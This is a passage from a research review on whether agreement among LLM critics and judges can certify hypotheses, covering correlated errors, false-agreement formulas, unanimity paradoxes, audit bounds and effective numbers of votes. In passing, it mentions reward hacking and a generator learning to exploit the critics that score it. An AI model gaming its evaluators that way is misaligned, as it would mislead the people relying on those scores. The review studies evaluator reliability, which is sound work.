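*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. On 100 items, the models agreed well with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.78) but less well with the labels that two human raters had settled on together (0.52 to 0.60). Someone who saw only the agreement among models would have overestimated their accuracy. However, the human labels were also uncertain, because the raters had agreed with each other at only about 0.59 before discussing their differences. The models therefore matched the final labels roughly as well as the raters had initially matched each other.

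Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that this happened more when both models were accurate.

Checking against outside evidence can expose some of these errors. Wang and colleagues used a single model as their panel, having it answer each medical-exam question eight times. Of its unanimous answers, 17.7% were wrong on one question set and 22.3% on another. They then asked the questions again and supplied retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer. The majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been right. Irrelevant documents changed just 1% of the wrong answers, so the changes depended on the content of the evidence. At least 73% of the wrong answers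 stayed the same despite the retrieved evidence.

### The false-agreement formula

How much do shared mistakes matter for a pair of critics? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as the event that two models both accept the same false claim. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their false-acceptance rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

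$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation. The formula is exact for two critics. For example:

| Each critic's false-acceptance rate | Error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
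| 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. In this example, switching to a critic from another family lowers false agreement by about 2 percentage points, while cutting each critic's false-acceptance rate from 30% to 20% lowers it by almost 7. A laboratory should usually choose a more accurate critic over a more unusual one, unless the unusual one is very different from its other critics.

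How often two critics both accept a false claim depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each one is. If one critic accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. They will both accept 5%, ten times as many, if the first critic accepts every false claim that the second does.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. The researchers measured each model's verdict both by the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's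 internal activations whether a claim is true.

When models answered yes or no, pairs of them jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said yes too readily. The rate fell to 13.3% after the researchers raised the threshold for a yes so that the models accepted claims as often as the probes did. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers, averaging 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the text answers.

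Pairing models from different families helped very little. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Knowing that two critics come from different companies is therefore little help in predicting how often they will fail together, and someone has to measure that pair to find out. The models judged short claims without writing out any reasoning, and current models that reason at length may behave differently.

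### Testing a claim against its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues also asked how much false agreement anyone can detect without knowing the right answers. Their test pairs each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which anyone can detect without knowing which claim is true.

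But a model can also reject the true claim and accept the false one. Its answers are then consistent, so the test cannot distinguish two models that both make this mistake from two that are both right. Suppose two critics judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The test detects those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

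The rate of joint contradictions is thus a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot establish a higher minimum without further assumptions. Without labels, the only upper limit that always holds for the share of jointly accepted claims that are false is 100%, because swapping which claim in a pair is true turns shared correctness into shared error without changing any verdict. Certifying a panel requires an upper limit below 100%, so agreement alone cannot certify it, however many hypotheses the panel judges.

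The test found a useful but incomplete share of the errors. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught 30% to 78% of the false agreement in the text answers, depending on the dataset. On the three harder datasets for which they could build opposites, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair jointly accepted was false, of which the test could prove only 2% to 11%. The test works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, so training critics to be consistent would push the minimum error it can prove towards zero, even if they kept making the same mistakes.

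Using the test on hypotheses requires careful wording. "Active GPR153 promotes neointima" and "active GPR153 reduces neointima" could both be false, since the receptor might have no effect. A valid opposite of the first statement is "active GPR153 does not promote neointima".

Two other approaches also turned out to need labels. A standard statistical method estimates error rates from patterns of agreement by assuming that errors are independent. On the film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models exceeded the limit on false agreement that this method implied. Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activations. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had learned from, where 0.5 is chance, but fell to about 0.65 on new datasets, which new hypotheses resemble more closely.

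### Why accept/reject verdicts are the hard case

Agreement was good evidence in Liu's mathematics experiments because wrong answers tended to differ from one another. That cannot happen in an accept/reject vote on a false hypothesis, because every critic that is wrong votes to accept it.

In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) derive a threshold above which agreement guarantees a correct answer. If a model's wrong answers always split evenly between at least two alternatives, no wrong answer can take more than half of the total, so an answer given more than half the time must be right. With three alternatives, the threshold is a third. If all the errors go to a single wrong answer, the threshold is 100%, and no amount of agreement guarantees correctness. Khanbayov and Kurban tested three vision-language models on charts redrawn in eight styles. When the most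 common answer was wrong, the errors were typically concentrated enough to put the threshold between 67% and 75%, even though most of the questions allowed more than two answers. They needed charts with known answers to calculate that threshold.

The table below is this report's own calculation from Liu's law, with *s* set to 1. It assumes that each critic accepts 30% of false hypotheses and 90% of true ones, that critics' errors on false hypotheses have a correlation of 0.36, and that 20% of candidate hypotheses are true.

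| Critics, all accepting | False hypotheses approved, if errors are independent | False hypotheses approved, correlation 0.36 | Chance that an approved one is true, correlation 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 2 | 9% | 16.6% | at most 58% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% | at most 67% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 3.3% | at most 87% |

The last column gives upper limits. Each critic accepts 90% of true hypotheses, so a panel can unanimously approve at most that share and will usually approve less. Reaching 87% takes nine approvals from correlated critics, compared with three from independent ones.

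The result depends on the correlation. At 0.25, the average for the text answers in Gorbett's study, the limits are 73% for three critics and 94% for nine. At 0.47, which Liu measured between models from different families, they are 61% and 78%. The table shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of a vote, but it is not an estimate for any real panel, because none of these correlations comes from research hypotheses.

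Another weakness of the calculation is that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together, as Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Three critics with the error rates and correlations in the table could jointly accept anywhere from 3.1% to 16.6% of false hypotheses. Liu's law gives 11% because it assumes a particular spread of difficulty. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. That statistical model differs from Liu's, and 17 problems is a small number, but estimates based on pairs may well be too optimistic for large panels.

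Experiments with yes/no verdicts show the same difficulty. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems and were unanimously wrong on 172, or 5.7%. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were right or wrong. The best three-member jury drawn from the top five judges was correct 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. These juries decided by majority, so the comparison does not test unanimity, but it shows how little the extra judges added.

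### Faults that affect every critic

In the table, adding critics always helps, though slowly. But if some hypotheses fool every critic, adding more may not help at all. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that unanimous evidence can then become less convincing as it accumulates.

One of their examples is a Roman pot dug up in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The first five positive results make a British origin more likely. Each further positive makes it less likely, because an ordinary British pot would probably have tested negative by then. A long enough run of positives mainly shows that the pot is one of the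 1%, so the probability of a British origin falls back towards 50%.

The same happens with witnesses at a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues took error rates from an experiment with mock witnesses and assumed that 1% of line-ups are badly biased against the suspect. If the odds of guilt were even at the start, confidence in the suspect's guilt began to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reached 95%. They note that under ancient Jewish law, a defendant in a capital case went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, voted unanimously to convict.

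The effect is large for the independent critics in the earlier example, where 20% of candidates are true. Suppose that 1% of hypotheses, true and false alike, are so familiar or well phrased that every critic accepts them. The chance that a unanimously approved hypothesis is true then peaks at about 93% with six critics and falls to 91% with nine and 77% with twenty. Without that 1%, the chance with nine critics would be 99.98%.

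Unanimity is suspicious here because each critic has a 10% chance of rejecting an ordinary true hypothesis, so such a hypothesis rarely wins all twenty votes. If critics accepted nearly every true hypothesis, extra approvals would stop helping but would do no harm. The suspicion also depends on the critics' votes carrying no information about the hypotheses that fool them. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the faulty test still carries a little information, confidence eventually rises again.

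Panels that average scores have a similar problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each judge's error into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* that belongs to that judge alone. If the judges' individual errors are independent and equally large, then for *J* judges

$$\text{variance of the average score's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

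Adding judges reduces the individual part of their error but not the shared part. Disagreement among the judges reflects only the individual part, so they can agree closely and all be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the scores alone. For example, three judges could give scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 to a hypothesis whose real quality is 4, or give the same scores to one whose real quality is 2 if every judge scores 2 points too high.

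Searching for high scores makes this worse, because a system that generates many candidates and keeps the best-scoring one tends to select those that the judges overrate. In Afrin and Shihab's analysis, the expected overstatement can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the judges' average score typically errs by half a point and the errors follow a bell curve, the winner's score could be inflated by up to about 1.1 points on average with 10 candidates, and 1.9 with 1,000. On BioDisco's scale from 0 to 5, inflation of that size could make a mediocre hypothesis look excellent.

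Checking the panel with a stronger model helps only if the stronger model is right. Its errors are indistinguishable from errors that the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside references whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. Most biomedical hypotheses have no exact verifier, so an experiment has to take its place.

### The reply: correlated agreement is still evidence

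Agreement still has some value as evidence, and its defenders can cite Goldman, who requires only partial independence. In the table above, a false hypothesis that one critic has approved has a 55% chance of winning the next critic's approval, while a true one has a chance of about 90% or more. The second approval therefore multiplies the odds of truth by roughly 1.6 to 1.8, well below the factor of 3 that an independent critic would provide. Even so, three correlated critics raise the chance of truth from 20% to as much as 67%.

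*When experts disagree* (2006), a direct reply to Goldman, argues that the principle that dependent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle looks too strict when, for example, someone chooses a teacher carefully and then repeats everything the teacher says, because the choice itself is some evidence that the teacher is reliable.

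The experiments mostly support this moderate view. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models to mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In all twelve comparisons, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when a model's repeated answers to a question agreed more. But the correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.59, and the largest model was the most overconfident. When at least 80% of its answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Most of the study concerned one model agreeing with itself, but an exploratory check found that some confident errors recurred in Anthropic's Claude models.

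The reply works well for someone deciding which hypotheses to look at first, since even weak evidence improves a ranking. It is much less helpful for certification. Under the table's assumptions, reaching a 95% chance of truth would take at least 22 unanimous critics, compared with four if they were independent. A laboratory would also need to know that the correlation was 0.36 and not 0.47, and that there was no group of hypotheses the whole panel misjudged. It could learn this only by testing the critics on hypotheses it already knew to be true or false.

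## The case for using critics as a filter with a measured error rate

A third position accepts that agreement is evidence and that critics share mistakes. Its supporters let critics rank and discard candidates, but they require an experiment, a proof or a person's judgment before accepting a hypothesis. If a laboratory records how often unanimously approved hypotheses turn out to be wrong, it can put an upper limit on the error rate of the panel's approvals.

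### Separating generation from acceptance

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, wants AI systems to "separate generation from acceptance", because a model can phrase a false hypothesis as fluently as a true one. In King's proposed design, a generator produces varied candidates. Independent modules then look up the closest earlier work, put each candidate into a formal or executable form, check its logic and units, and derive predictions from it. They reject any candidate that no experiment could tell apart from its rivals. King also wants every module to come with measurable claims about its competence and limits. For a panel of critics, those would include its false-acceptance rate.

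*Autonomous Research Agents* reaches much the same conclusion for AI research. Automated reviewers can sort papers and catch checklist violations at almost no cost, but the survey argues that they can't be the final check unless something else verifies their verdicts. One reason is that the reviewer often comes from the same model family as the system it reviews.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, with Ada Fang and three others, 2026) leaves the choice of experiments to scientists, while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. A laboratory would need such a record to measure its critics' error rate.

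The final decision can rest on more than an experiment. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), a model proposes assumptions, a scientist approves or rejects each one, and the proof checker Lean tests the logic.

### What a weak critic is worth

A critic can be useful for choosing candidates long before it is good enough to certify them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulates a system that generates *N* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, then

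$$\text{expected quality of the chosen candidate} = \rho \times \text{expected quality of the best of } N$$

Here quality is in standard deviations above the average candidate, and ρ is the correlation between the critic's scores and true quality. A critic with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the gain of a perfect one. Letting it choose from 1,000 candidates works about as well as letting a perfect critic choose from 12. Generating the extra candidates is worthwhile when each one costs a few cents.

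The chosen candidate can still be false, and the formula assumes that the generator hasn't learned to exploit the critic. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* warns that LLM judges and other substitutes for exact checks fail under enough optimisation pressure.

A filter also needs a different voting rule from a certificate. In hard discovery problems, valid solutions are rare and throwing one away may lose an important discovery. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore asks a verifier to protect valid candidates first, and only then to save experts' time. Unanimous approval has the opposite priority. Take the earlier example of three independent critics that each accept 90% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones, with 1,000 candidates of which 200 are true:

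| Rule | True hypotheses kept | False hypotheses kept | Share of kept hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only if all three accept | 146 | 22 | 87% |
| Keep if at least two accept | 194 | 173 | 53% |
| Keep unless all three reject | 200 | 526 | 28% |

The strictest rule suits a laboratory that can run only a few dozen experiments. The loosest rule removes a third of the false hypotheses and almost none of the true ones, so it suits a group with many reviewers. A laboratory could use both, discarding what every critic rejects and testing first what every critic accepts. Mistakes that the critics share weaken both rules, because the critics then unanimously accept more false hypotheses and unanimously reject more true ones.

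### The audit calculation

To put an error limit on unanimous approval, a laboratory can audit it:

1. Fix the panel, including its prompts and cut-offs, and run it on a batch of hypotheses.
2. Pick a random sample of the hypotheses that every critic approved.
3. Find out whether each one is true, and count the false ones.
4. Work out the highest error rate that would still give so few errors at least 5% of the time.

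For *k* errors among *n* audited approvals, this 95% upper limit is the rate *R* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^i(1-R)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *R*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives a limit of 2.95% for 100 audited approvals and 13.9% for 20.

| Audited approvals | Found to be wrong | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 63% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
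| 45 | 2 | 13% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 2 | 6% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The top row has three cases, the number Hakken sent to the laboratory. Even three successes out of three would not rule out an error rate of 63%. The row with 45 cases uses Naik's exam questions, where the observed error rate was only 4.4%.

A good panel can fail a short audit. If 2% of a panel's approvals are wrong, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without an error. An audit that allows two errors needs 124 cases to support a 5% limit on the error rate, and the same panel would pass that audit 55% of the time. A laboratory that wants a 5% limit should therefore plan for well over 59 experiments.

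The calculation is valid for a panel chosen before the audit. Suppose a laboratory tests ten panels, each wrong on 5% of its approvals, on separate sets of 59 cases and keeps any panel that makes no errors. There is about a 40% chance that at least one panel passes by luck. The laboratory can avoid this problem by choosing a panel on one set of hypotheses and auditing it on another.

Three conditions have to hold for the limit to apply to new hypotheses:

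- **The audited cases resemble the new ones.** A panel audited on well-studied cancer proteins may do much worse on an obscure plant virus.
- **The labels record truth.** If the label is a reviewer's opinion, the audit limits how often the panel disagrees with reviewers.
- **The generator and the critics stay the same.** A new model version or a rewritten prompt can change the error rate. So can training the generator to win the panel's approval, even if nobody touches the critics.

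### A guarantee of agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a system with a guarantee of this type. Its judges compare two pieces of text, such as two summaries, and pick the better one. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a cut-off, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

The confidence score is a measure of agreement. Jung and colleagues prompt the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and average the answers. They then use a calibration sample to set the cut-off. Starting from the strictest value, they compute an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with people, and they loosen the cut-off step by step as long as that limit stays within the target. Fixing the order of the tests in advance prevents the kind of chance pass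 that comes from trying ten panels.

In a test on a set of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with the human majority, using 500 labelled comparisons and accepting a 10% risk of missing the target. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave verdicts on 55.7% of the comparisons. When GPT-4's cut-off was instead chosen from the observed disagreement rate, without calculating an upper limit for the true rate, it met the target in only 47.5% of splits. An observed error rate just below the target is therefore a poor basis for a certificate.

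The majority's preference is a reasonable ground truth when people compare summaries, but not when the question is whether a receptor thickens blood vessels, because experts can all be wrong too. *Autonomous Research Agents* makes a related objection to the method, that "calibration audits the estimator, not the oracle". This is a fair criticism when the labels are opinions. If the labels were experimental results, the same arithmetic would limit how often the verdicts are wrong about the world, though it would not make the critics more accurate.

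To test the system on cases that differ from the calibration sample, Jung and colleagues calibrated it on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its targets more than 90% of the time. That is encouraging for small changes, but moving to a new area of biology is a much bigger change than switching to a new chatbot that answers familiar kinds of question.

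### How many experiments another judge can save

A laboratory short of experimental results might ask a stronger model to grade the approved hypotheses, and use a few experiments to correct for that model's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much this can save when the aim is to estimate an AI model's average score on a test. The basic estimate is

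$$\text{average verdict on unlabelled cases} + \text{average of (truth} - \text{verdict) on labelled cases}$$

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Dorner and colleagues prove that even the best unbiased method of combining the two kinds of data stretches the labels by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. The factor is then at most 2. Even an unlimited supply of free verdicts can replace no more than half of the labels.

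In tests on two benchmarks, the savings were usually smaller than that. With simple right/wrong verdicts, they exceeded a factor of 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities increased the savings slightly.

For a panel of critics, the share of approved hypotheses that are true takes the place of the model's score. If 95% of approvals are true, a further judge can cut the number of experiments by more than half only if it is right more than 95% of the time. A more accurate panel therefore makes it harder to find a judge that can replace many of the experiments. If 80% of approvals are true and the judge accepts 90% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, the formula gives a factor of 1.5, so 66 experiments and many verdicts from the judge estimate the error rate about as precisely as 100 experiments alone. These figures describe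 the precision of an average, so they are only a rough guide to the exact limits in the audit table and don't show whether any single hypothesis is true.

A judge's verdicts can also be useless even when they usually match the truth. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but saves no experiments.

Dorner and colleagues note that savings can be larger if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Neither condition is likely to hold for untested hypotheses, because judging their truth is the hard part and known outcomes are scarce.

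### Learning what a pattern of votes is worth

Known answers can also improve how a panel combines its verdicts. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, asked three small open-weight models questions on school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. A separate program, trained on about 3,200 questions with known answers, then chose among the models' answers. It used features such as the similarity of the answers, each model's stated confidence and each model's usual accuracy on that kind of question.

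The best single model was right 55.6% of the time on average. A majority vote reached 52.2%, probably because it counted the weaker models' votes equally. The trained program reached 60.3%. In a test with a slightly less accurate version, removing the features that measured agreement lowered accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, more than removing any other group. Agreement was useful here, but the program needed known answers to learn how much weight to give it. The program was still a little overconfident, since answers it rated 80–90% likely to be right were right about 78% of the time.

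These figures deserve limited weight. One of Kallem's case studies describes two models giving a truthful answer while a larger group repeats a myth, which is impossible with only three models. The models were also small, and the program had to choose an answer to every question, whereas a filter can withhold approval. Kallem acknowledges that the program may do worse on unfamiliar tasks and needs retraining whenever the models change.

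### New hypotheses and late results

That dependence on familiar tasks is the most serious problem for measured error rates, because research hypotheses are supposed to be new. Bolder hypotheses are also probably less likely to be true, and a lower base rate raises the share of approvals that are wrong even if the critics don't change. For the three independent critics above, that share is 3.6% if half of the candidates are true and 41% if one in twenty is. An error limit measured on safe ideas could therefore be about eleven times too low for speculative ones.

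One partial remedy is to measure how often the panel accepts true hypotheses and how often it accepts false ones, then use both rates to recalculate the share of wrong approvals for each new batch. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a similar idea to evaluate models, building the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. But the laboratory would have to guess how many of the new candidates are true, and unfamiliar false hypotheses may fool the critics more often than familiar ones.

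Calibrating on old hypotheses can also make a critic look more accurate than it is, because it may have seen the published results during training. King therefore asks for tests on unresolved problems, with an experiment or a proof to settle each one afterwards.

Those results arrive slowly. Zitnik's review describes feedback from biomedical tests as sparse, delayed and noisy, unlike in mathematics and program search, where a system can often check a candidate immediately. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) also identifies slow and expensive verification as a bottleneck for systems that learn by generating, testing and improving. A laboratory that settles 20 approved hypotheses a year needs five years to audit 100, and it has to restart the count if it replaces one of its critics during that time.

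Noise also makes the audit harder to pass. If an experiment fails to confirm a true hypothesis 10% of the time, a perfect panel would still show about ten apparent errors in 100 audits, and the upper limit on its error rate would be around 16%. Repeating the failed experiments would lower that limit but add further delay.

The hypotheses that get results early may also be unrepresentative. Scientists tend to test ideas that look promising or are cheap to check, so finding no errors among those reveals little about the rest. The audit therefore has to use a random sample of approvals, including expensive and unfashionable ones. Some approved hypotheses can't be tested yet. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that current benchmarks can check whether a system rediscovers a published finding, whether existing data support a claim, or whether a hypothesis passes a statistical test that can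 be run now. An idea that none of these checks can assess may be the most valuable one in the batch.

A certificate is most realistic where a laboratory tests many similar hypotheses quickly. The robot scientist Eve, for example, screens chemical compounds for early drug discovery. A laboratory with a similar system could test hundreds of predictions about one drug target. The resulting error limit would cover further predictions about that target, as long as they came from the same generator and were reviewed by the same critics. For a different target, the laboratory would need a new audit.

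## How many independent opinions a panel of models provides

The first two positions disagree mainly about how often critics make the same mistakes, which anyone can measure with a set of questions and their correct answers. In the most detailed measurement published so far, Kohli found that nine judges gave about as much information as two independent votes.

### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli used nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "A man is tuning a guitar" neither implies nor contradicts "The man is about to give a concert". The 1,000 pairs came from the MNLI dataset. A hundred people had already labelled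 each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

Kohli then noted which pairs each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation φ between the errors of every two judges. It averaged 0.391. To turn this into a number of votes, Kohli borrowed a formula from survey research, where ten people from one street give a pollster less information than ten people from all over the country. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote's error by *k*. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number, the panel's effective number of votes:

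$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For Kohli's panel this gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent votes approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Three judges with this correlation are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, five are equivalent to 2.0, and a hundred would be equivalent to 2.5.

Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations better fits a short everyday story. Both also have 100 human labels per item. RewardBench asks which of two chatbot replies is better. The last column below comes from a simulation of nine judges with the same error rates, voting independently.

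| Test | Effective votes | Majority correct | Best single judge correct | Majority correct if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority never beat the best judge by more than 0.2 percentage points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, since a user without the right answers doesn't know which judge is best. But the majority also fell short of independent voting. Hard questions can contribute to this shortfall because they make any group of judges fail together. The simulation accounts for difficulty by using separate error rates for items with low, moderate and high human disagreement. On MNLI, this explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty. Difficulty may explain more than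 that, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. For certification, the cause hardly matters, because a shared error is equally damaging whether it comes from a hard question or a common bias.

### What unanimity was worth

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items. They were right on 290 of these (90.9%) and wrong on 29. When they disagreed at all, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Sorting the items by how the votes split shows how much a single dissent mattered:

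| Split | Items | Majority correct | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | about 99.99% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

On the other 111 items, the votes went to all three labels.

Unanimous answers were right far more often than the average majority answer (72.0%), and accuracy was 12 points lower when one judge dissented. These are good reasons to prefer a unanimity rule to a majority rule. But about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong. By the audit calculation given earlier, 29 errors in 319 cases give an upper limit of about 12% on the error rate, so unanimity on this panel could not have certified an error rate of 5% or less.

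The result is roughly what two independent judges would achieve. Kohli's judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. If two independent judges with that accuracy agreed, and their mistakes were split evenly between the two wrong labels, they would be right about 90% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because the real judges' mistakes were more often "contradiction" than the other wrong label.

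An accept/reject vote would probably have done worse. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but on 22 of them they split between the two wrong labels. With only one wrong label available, all 51 would have been unanimous errors, and 15% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people chose the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison favours people, because their simulated votes came from the same labels that defined the right answers.

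### Choosing the judges better

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and cut the majority's accuracy to 69.2%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap to independent voting on one dataset and less on the others.

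Choosing different judges helped more. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, to 0.60, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first pair was equivalent to 1.72 independent votes, slightly more than the average panel of three. The best panel of five was equivalent to 2.17, about the same as all nine judges. A laboratory could therefore save money by dropping redundant critics, but it needs items with known answers to identify them.

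Adding a judge that differs from the others helps only if that judge is also accurate. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models, and on a hard general-knowledge test a trio's majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member. When the members were about equally accurate, trios of different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. Their errors correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers.

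### Voting on questions that nobody can check

Repeated sampling works well in mathematics and programming, where a checker can pick out the correct attempts. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked whether voting can take the checker's place. They gave five open-weight models four sets of yes/no questions: 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and 100 each on general knowledge, on whether a scenario makes sense, and on events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers combined its answers in five ways:

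- **Majority:** take the more common answer.
- **Highest confidence:** take the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
- **Confidence weighting:** give confident answers more weight.
- **Popularity weighting:** weight answers by how popular the model predicts they will be.
- **Surprisingly popular:** take the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

The last rule can select the correct answer even when only a minority knows it. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted, so the correct answer gets more votes than the group as a whole predicts.

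None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer. On the forecasting questions, single answers were right 49% to 53% of the time and majorities 45% to 54%, so both were about as good as a coin toss. On general knowledge, voting raised one model from 74% to 80% and left three of the five unchanged. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model did much worse than a coin toss, with majorities right 9% to 29% of the time. That exam is unusually hard for models because its questions were selected from ones that leading models had failed, but the results still show that 25 votes can't correct a model that leans towards the wrong answer.

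The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. With 35 to 100 questions per set, the study could easily have missed gains of a few points. The common-sense results also look odd, because GPT-OSS-120B's single answers were right 65% of the time but its majority answers only 41%, even though the models' most common answers on that set hardly ever changed across randomness settings. A scoring problem seems more likely than a real effect of voting.

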